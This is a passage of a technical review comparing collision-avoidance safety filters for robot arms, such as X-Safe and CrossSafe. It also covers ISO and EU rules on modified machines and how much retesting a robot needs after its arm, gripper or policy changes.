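Beaudin and colleagues set ε to 0.02 and δ to 0.005, so they can be 99.5% confident that at most 2% of the region's volume leads to a collision. The confidence falls over a sequence of actions, and for eight actions the chance that at least one region exceeds the 2% limit could be as high as 4%.

This would mean a 2% chance of collision per action if the policy were equally likely to choose any point in the region, but a trained policy favors some points over others. If it is reaching for a can between two jars, the 2% of points that cause a collision may be exactly the ones it is likely to choose. Beaudin and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable and add extra samples around the intended movement, but they also call for more tests.

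The experiments may also have used too few samples. With these settings and a natural logarithm, the paper's formula requires about 2,100, roughly twice as many as they used. The stated confidence may therefore not strictly apply to the results, although the measured collision rates were low.

### Two arms, two policies

In simulation, a Franka Panda had to pick a can from a cluttered bin. Across 200 episodes, the robot using the policy alone succeeded 73.3% of the time and was in collision for 31.3% of time steps. With X-Safe, it succeeded 66.4% of the time and was in collision for 0.04% of time steps (0.02% elsewhere in the paper). RAIL, an earlier filter that uses a simplified model of the robot, allowed collisions in 0.8% of time steps and lowered success to 53.2%.

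These percentages count time steps, so they aren't comparable with CrossSafe's share of episodes. At 0.04%, the 200 episodes would contain about 85 colliding steps. These could be a few long collisions or brief touches in dozens of episodes.

The hardware test used an xArm7 with a policy trained on 100 demonstrations. Beaudin and colleagues put a cylinder in the arm's usual path and ran each setup 25 times. Without the X-Safe filter, the arm hit something in every run and completed 52% of them. With the filter, it hit nothing and completed 44%, but successful runs took 97 seconds on average instead of 54. In the failed runs, the policy steered the arm toward the obstacle and the filter steered it away, so the arm moved back and forth without getting past.

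There were no collisions in 25 runs, though the true collision rate could still be as high as about 11% at 95% confidence. There were also none in another 20 runs where a camera estimated the obstacle's position.

The Franka and the xArm7 each had its own policy, so the tests show that the filter works on both arms with largely the same settings. They don't show whether it can protect people, or even objects, from a policy transferred from one arm to the other.

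### Filters that respond to moving obstacles

X-Safe assumes that objects stay put while the arm moves. Two other filters that use the target arm's own geometry take moving obstacles into account. Both use a control barrier function, which limits how fast the arm can approach an obstacle:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Agarwal sets α to 10 per second. If h is the distance to the obstacle, an arm 20 cm away can approach at up to 2 m/s, and an arm 2 cm away at up to 0.2 m/s. The rule doesn't include the arm's mass or brakes, but the arm can follow it only if its brakes are strong enough for its mass. At 20 cm and 2 m/s, the arm would have to slow down at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration due to gravity. Wilkinson and colleagues' guarantee therefore holds only if the robot's controller follows the commanded speeds closely enough.

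In simulations with moving objects, Agarwal's filter reduced how often the robot disturbed the object, from 65.6% of episodes to 27.3%. On a physical SO-101 arm, contacts fell from 11 to 3 in 16 episodes. When no command satisfies the rule, however, the filter carries out the policy's original command, so it offers no protection in those cases.

Wilkinson and colleagues' filter maps occupied space from sensor data many times a second and protects the whole arm. In simulation, it raised the share of episodes without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, and task success from 49.1% to 55.5%. When the filter ignored the object in the gripper, only 76.7% of episodes were collision-free. So even a filter computed for the right arm has to update its model during a task to include what the arm is holding.

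The filter also ran on a physical Franka while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. The calculated safety value stayed positive through two completed tasks. This is encouraging, but it is a single demonstration with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, and an obstacle can still move too fast for the map to update or the arm to avoid it.

### Sharing prediction but keeping the limits separate

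In the design by Zhong and colleagues, a policy or planner proposes up to 16 short action sequences. A shared model predicts the outcome of each and ranks them by progress and risk. The model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts future internal features of a scene instead of future images.

A separate module for each robot then rejects any sequence that fails one of eight checks. The checks cover collisions with the surroundings, self-collision, joint limits, speed and acceleration, balance, slopes and steps, stopping distance, and forbidden areas. The stopping check requires that the robot can still brake safely after carrying out the next part of the sequence.

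A rejected sequence stays rejected, however high it ranks. If no sequence passes, the robot stops, then tries to back up, plan again or call a person. Adding a robot requires writing a specification for it and verifying its safe stop, but no retraining.

Zhong and colleagues tested this design only in part. They ran 600 episodes per setup on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated tasks for one kind of arm.

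| Setup | Task success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% |
| With the limits module only | 55% | 4% |
| With learned ranking only | 59% | 9% |
| With both | 62% | 3% |

The limits module accounted for most of the reduction in collisions. Adding the learned ranking lowered the collision rate by one more percentage point, or about six episodes in 600, which could easily be chance. The ranking did help the robot complete tasks.

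The paper's separate results for collision prediction are hard to trust. It reports that random guessing missed 88% of collisions at a threshold chosen to catch 90% of them, when the miss rate should be about 10%.

The central claim about different robots remains untested. Zhong and colleagues planned an experiment with several robots but did not run it, and did not try the system on a physical robot. The results support separate, fixed limits on one simulated arm, but don't show that the shared predictor works on a second arm or that engineers can write a reliable specification for it.

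### Reusing a filter with a margin

A team could also reuse an old filter and make it more cautious to allow for the new body. Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, do this by subtracting a margin from the old safety value:

new value = old value − margin for the mismatch

In the braking example, the value was 7.5 cm on the arm with good brakes and −5 cm on the other arm. A margin of 12.5 cm would correct the old filter at that speed. But at 1 m/s the stopping distances are 50 cm and 100 cm, so the margin would have to be 50 cm.

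Choosing the margin therefore requires measuring or modeling the new body to learn how it differs from the original. Bousias and colleagues prove that the method works if the margin meets certain conditions. They demonstrate it by moving a filter from a simplified model of a drone to a full model, but they don't demonstrate it between two robot arms.

Lin and colleagues estimate the mismatch while the robot moves, by comparing its recent motion with what a simple model predicts. Their filter then guards against the worst disturbance within that estimate. One trained filter protected a four-legged robot under several controllers and on different terrain. All the tests used the same model of robot, so they don't show whether the filter transfers to a different body.

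### What each approach needs

| | CrossSafe | X-Safe | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot model | Links, joints and speed limits | Links, joints and collision shapes | The same, plus acceleration and braking limits |
| Scene model | Color and depth images from calibrated cameras | Position and size of each object | Map of occupied space |
| Training data | 400 recordings from four robots, plus practice in simulation | None for the filter | None for the limits, but successes and failures for the predictor |
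| Robots tested | Five, all simulated | Two, one of them physical | One, simulated |

For avoiding collisions, current evidence favors computing the geometry for each robot. CrossSafe also needs a description of the target robot, so sharing a filter doesn't save a team the work of preparing that description. Sharing does avoid the need for the list of objects that X-Safe requires, but Wilkinson and colleagues also avoid it by mapping occupied space directly.

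Shared learning could be more useful for hazards that don't depend on distance, such as a cup about to spill. Beaudin and colleagues leave spills to future work because their method needs a quick way to check for each hazard. CrossSafe doesn't test this either, since its only hazard is a box.

None of the three approaches checks how hard the gripper squeezes. In CrossSafe, the planner controls the gripper and the filter doesn't intervene. A collision filter must let the robot touch the object it is meant to pick up, so Wilkinson and colleagues erase that object from their map. In the invented table-clearing example, a filter could keep the arm away from everyone and still let the gripper crush the glass.

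CrossSafe's measure of distance includes the shape of a held object but not its weight. X-Safe's calculation uses only geometry, so it also ignores weight. Zhong and colleagues check stopping distance, but their guarantee doesn't cover payloads missing from the robot's specification. If the specification assumes an empty gripper, an arm carrying a full jug could stop later than the check predicts.

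**Moving people.** CrossSafe used a stationary box in training and testing, and Beaudin and colleagues leave people to future work. Zhong and colleagues warn that a person could move into the arm's path after the check. The filters by Agarwal and by Wilkinson and colleagues update more often than a policy does, but they only try to prevent contact and don't limit its force if it happens.

X-Safe and CrossSafe both depend on an accurate description of the robot. Suppose a technician fits fingers 4 cm longer than the old ones and doesn't update the description file. X-Safe would compute its safe region for the shorter fingers. The real fingertips could hit a hand while the simulator still showed a 3 cm gap, and the statistical test would still pass. CrossSafe takes its link positions from the same kind of file, so its training on other robots wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake. None of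 the three papers reports a test with a wrong description, though Beaudin and colleagues enlarged the obstacle by 2 mm to allow for errors in its estimated position.

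## Testing a robot again after its body changes

Old test results, like an outdated robot description, can mislead engineers. The results apply to the robot as it was when tested, and some stop being true when a part changes. A team that fits a new gripper has to work out which results it can still use.

Kim and colleagues distinguish between transferring capability and transferring safety. They warn that a policy moved from simulation to hardware may still place objects accurately while exceeding force limits or stopping too late. They want developers to state explicitly what they need to validate again whenever the robot, sensors, action space, data or model changes. They leave the details to future work, but the mechanisms in the previous sections suggest most of what needs to be validated again.

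| What changes | Results that expire | Results that may remain usable |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | Action scale, speed, impact force, stopping distance, clearance | Calibration of the gripper's force |
| Gripper or fingertips | Grip force, contact pressure, clearance around the hand | Stopping distance, if the total load stays within the tested range |
| Payload | Impact force, stopping distance, the grip needed to prevent slipping | Action units, clearance of the empty arm |
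| Sensors | Any behavior that a reading triggers, thresholds of failure detectors | Braking distance, impact force at a given speed |
| Controller | Speed, impact force, stopping distance, elbow position | Masses and dimensions |
| Policy weights | Every test of learned caution | Physical measurements, if the policy keeps to the tested speeds and postures |

### From a collaborative robot to a collaborative application

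Manufacturers have long sold some robot arms as "collaborative robots", or cobots. Zanella and colleagues warn that this label can lead people to believe the arm is inherently safe and neglect other precautions.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 drops the term "collaborative robot". BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) reproduces the introduction to Part 2, which states that "only the application can be developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application". The application includes the objects the robot handles, the task program and the supporting equipment. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), Part 1 covers the robot as partly completed machinery, and Part 2 covers its integration into a complete system for a specific use. A fine-tuned policy serves as a task program, so new weights arguably change the application even when the hardware stays the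 same.

This leaves much of the work to the integrator, the company that combines the arm, gripper and software for a particular job. Part 2 has sections on setting the tool's reference point and the payload, exchanging end effectors, and verifying both safety function settings and limits on contact with people. One annex is entirely about validating applications that rely on power and force limiting. *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* (van der Hoeven, 2025) reports that the United States has adopted the same approach.

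Some of the manufacturer's evidence remains useful after a robot's body changes. According to ANSI, the US standards body, the new Part 1 specifies a test for the maximum force of certain robots. An integrator could keep the result of that test after changing the gripper, but it wouldn't cover the new gripper's sharp edges or the weight of a full jug.

Part 2 applies to workplaces where the public has restricted access or none, and the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes household robots and service robots that the public can approach, such as a table-clearing robot in a public restaurant. The tests below would be just as necessary for that robot, particularly because customers may include children.

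### What EU law requires after a modification

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, manufacturers have to follow the older Machinery Directive. According to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, there is no transitional period in which they can choose between the two.

Under the Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it, including assessing it and declaring that it meets the requirements. Non-professional users who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt.

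The definition covers only physical or digital changes that the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Suppose the company in the table-clearing example had kept its old arm and fitted only a heavier gripper. If the gripper required a new laser scanner connected to the safety controller, the change would probably be substantial. If a lower speed setting were enough, the change probably wouldn't be substantial, even though the old force measurements would no longer apply. A company therefore can't use the legal definition to decide whether to repeat its tests.

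A company that buys a new arm and combines it with a gripper to make a machine for its own use is probably the machine's manufacturer from the start, so it would have a manufacturer's duties even if it never modified the machine.

Fine-tuning also counts as a digital change, but a manufacturer that sells a robot for customers to fine-tune has arguably foreseen it. The Regulation also requires machines to identify the software they need to operate safely and to collect evidence of changes to software or its configuration. If the file of normalization statistics counts as software or configuration, swapping it should leave a record.

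Under the Regulation, safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour" need an assessment involving an independent body. The Regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers a learned safety filter whose weights stay fixed after training.

The European Union amended the Regulation in July 2026 but did not change the definition of substantial modification or the January date. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a further act will move the requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the Regulation and must apply by 2 August 2028.

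### A test sequence for the table-clearing robot

In the example, the company moved its policy to a heavier arm with a position-controlled gripper and no touch sensing, then fine-tuned it on 150 demonstrations. The sequence below is one way to test the result. It starts with the cheapest and least dangerous checks, and later tests use measurements from earlier ones. Instrumented dummies replace people throughout.

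| Test | What to measure | What counts as failure | Earlier result it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action units and limits, arm unloaded | Direction, distance and rate of each commanded step | Wrong direction, wrong size, or motion beyond a set limit | The old robot's action scale and speeds |
| Speed, impact and stopping at the worst load and posture | Speed near people, peak and sustained force, distance traveled after a stop signal | More than 280 N briefly or 140 N sustained on a hand, or a stop longer than planned | The old arm's force and stopping measurements |
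| Whole-arm clearance | Smallest gap between a dummy and any part of the arm or held object | Contact, or a gap below the required margin | Collision tests on the old arm, or of the hand alone |
| Grip force | Force at each finger, and slipping during the fastest lift | Force above the object's breaking point, or a slip | The old gripper's force readings |
| Sensor faults | Motion and force after engineers disconnect, bias or delay each sensor | The robot exceeds a limit before it stops | The old robot's fault tests and alarm thresholds |
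| Caution before and after fine-tuning | Commands and physical margins in matched scenes | A margin below its limit, or a lost response to a person | Earlier tests of the policy's behavior |

To check the action units, engineers can run Tai's comparison of normalization statistics before the arm moves. They can then command one small step along each axis and measure where the hand goes.

A slow speed is sensible at this stage, but it doesn't make contact safe. IBF Solutions lists a mandatory reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 mm/s. At that speed, the collision model gives a force of about 265 N on a clamped hand for an arm with an effective mass of 15 kg. This force is just within the limit for brief contact but nearly twice the limit for sustained contact, so everyone should stay out of reach. Engineers also need to repeat the check at working speed, because a slow run doesn't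 test whether the higher limits work.

The posture that produces the hardest impact may not be the one that takes longest to stop. Svarny and colleagues measured generally higher forces near the robot's base, but an outstretched arm may take longer to stop. The company should test the arm both near the base and outstretched, holding the heaviest jug it will carry, and repeat the stopping test after a long shift, when the robot is warm. If the robot could reach someone's face, the force limit there is 65 N, even for brief contact.

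The force sensor also has to be fast enough to detect a brief impact. Kim and colleagues describe a system that counts a trial as failed if the force exceeds 30 N for three consecutive steps. That rule can detect steady pressure but could miss an impact. With a 15 kg arm and a clamped hand, the collision model predicts that the force peaks after about 22 milliseconds and contact ends after about 44. A sensor that takes a reading every 50 milliseconds could miss the whole collision.

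To test clearance, the robot should repeat its ordinary movements with dummies in the seats where people will sit. Engineers should record which part comes closest to a dummy, so they know whether the problem is the elbow, the gripper or a long ladle. They should also record the elbow's speed, since it can move much faster than the hand near full reach. The clearance must include the stopping distance from the previous test.

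**Grip.** A load cell shaped like a glass can measure how hard the gripper squeezes without breaking anything. The test should include load cells of different widths, since a stiff gripper that closes to a commanded width could break a glass only 1 mm wider than expected. The slip test should use wet glasses as well as dry ones.

**Sensor faults.** The robot can fail part of this test even with no fault added, because it has no touch reading and its gripper keeps holding a glass when a dummy hand tugs at it. The company would need another way to trigger the release, such as a wrist sensor, and would then have to test faults in that sensor too. If the policy relies on a camera to notice hands, testing with that camera covered or shifted is equally important. Any automatic failure detector also needs new thresholds. Kim and colleagues warn that a detector calibrated for one robot and set of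 sensors may not be valid on another.

A policy fine-tuned for a new robot may act less cautiously because it has forgotten what it learned or because what it learned doesn't suit the new body. To tell which, testers run the original and fine-tuned policies through the same scenes on the old robot, then run the fine-tuned policy through them on the new robot. Each scene needs a matched version without the hazard, for example the same table with and without a hand beside the glass.

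Testers need the version without a hand to distinguish caution from general slowness. Suppose that the original policy moves at 10 cm/s at an empty table and 4 cm/s near a hand, and the fine-tuned policy moves at 4 cm/s in both cases. A test run only with a hand present would show no change, even though the policy no longer slows down for people. If the company later sped up the whole policy to save time, the robot would move as fast near a hand as at an empty table.

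The results should also report safety separately from task success. Kim and colleagues suggest recording enough to distinguish safe success, safe failure, unsafe success and unsafe failure. For example, a robot that stops clearing a plate because a child reaches across the table has failed the task but passed the safety test.

### How little a clean run proves

Suppose the robot completes 100 trials near a dummy hand with no safety failures. If each trial has the same probability p of failure and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

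(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 trials, p is 2.95%. If the robot works near a hand 200 times a day, that rate would mean about six failures a day. The true rate could be far lower, but the test can't show that.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

If a robot fails once in 100 trials, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 4.7%. Even a low failure rate can be serious for a busy machine. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements.

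The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the robot's real work. If the company sets up 10 scenes and runs each one 10 times, and each scene always gives the same result, the 100 runs count as only 10 independent trials. The failure rate could then be as high as about 26%.

Comparisons before and after fine-tuning have a similar problem. Suppose the original policy passes all 100 matched scenes and the fine-tuned one fails three. If the two policies were equally cautious, all three failures would still come from the fine-tuned one by chance one time in eight, because (1/2)³ = 1/8. With five failures, the chance would be 1 in 32. The company should still investigate three failures, because one video of a gripper closing on a hand may be enough to show the cause.

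Measuring how far impact forces fall below the limit gives more information than counting failures. If the limit is 140 N, 30 impacts that average 80 N and vary by about 10 N leave a wide margin. If the average were 125 N with the same spread, the margin would be small, even though more than nine in ten impacts would pass. But such measurements can't rule out a rare event that never occurred in the tests, such as the policy failing to detect a hand in a dark sleeve.

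### Reusing results from a similar robot

Full retesting takes a long time. At one minute each, 2,995 trials take about 50 hours. A company that uses four arms with three grippers has 12 combinations, which would take about 600 hours to test for a single behavior. Each new version of the policy could require repeating all of these tests. Kim and colleagues consider reducing this burden an important research problem.

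Reusing old results can greatly reduce the number of new trials needed. Suppose the old arm completed 3,000 trials without a failure and the new arm has completed 100 without one. If both arms have the same failure rate, the combined 3,100 trials show with 95% confidence that it is below about 0.1%. The new arm's trials alone give a limit of 2.95%, about 30 times as high. The lower limit therefore depends almost entirely on assuming that the arms are equivalent, which the tests were supposed to establish.

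General similarity between robots is weak evidence for that assumption. The KUKA and UR10e comparison showed that a lighter arm can need a lower speed than a heavier one. CrossSafe's shared filter reduced collisions on four new robots but increased them on a fifth.

The case for reusing old test results is stronger when it covers one physical effect at a time. If the arm and controller stay the same and the new gripper is lighter, the old stopping distance at full load should still be a reasonable upper limit. This reasoning doesn't work for grip force if the new gripper has harder fingertips.

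When the case is less clear, the company could treat its old results as predictions and test them. For example, it might measure the impact force at several points, including the worst ones. If the measurements match the old force map, the company has a reason to keep it. If they don't, the company has spent an hour learning that it needs a new one. This works for force and stopping distance, which vary over a range that engineers can sample. It works less well for a policy's reaction to people, because a few good trials are weak evidence of how the policy will react in unusual scenes.

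The company can also avoid repeating physical tests every time it fine-tunes the policy, because impact force at a given speed, load and posture doesn't depend on the policy's weights. If the robot's controller enforces the tested speed limit, a new policy can't exceed it, and engineers can spend their time on changes in behavior. Limits enforced independently of the policy can also reduce the number of behavioral trials. For example, with a reliable 8 N cap on the gripper's force, the company wouldn't need thousands of trials to show that the policy never crushes a glass that breaks at 10 N, but it would still have to check that the robot doesn't drop the glass.
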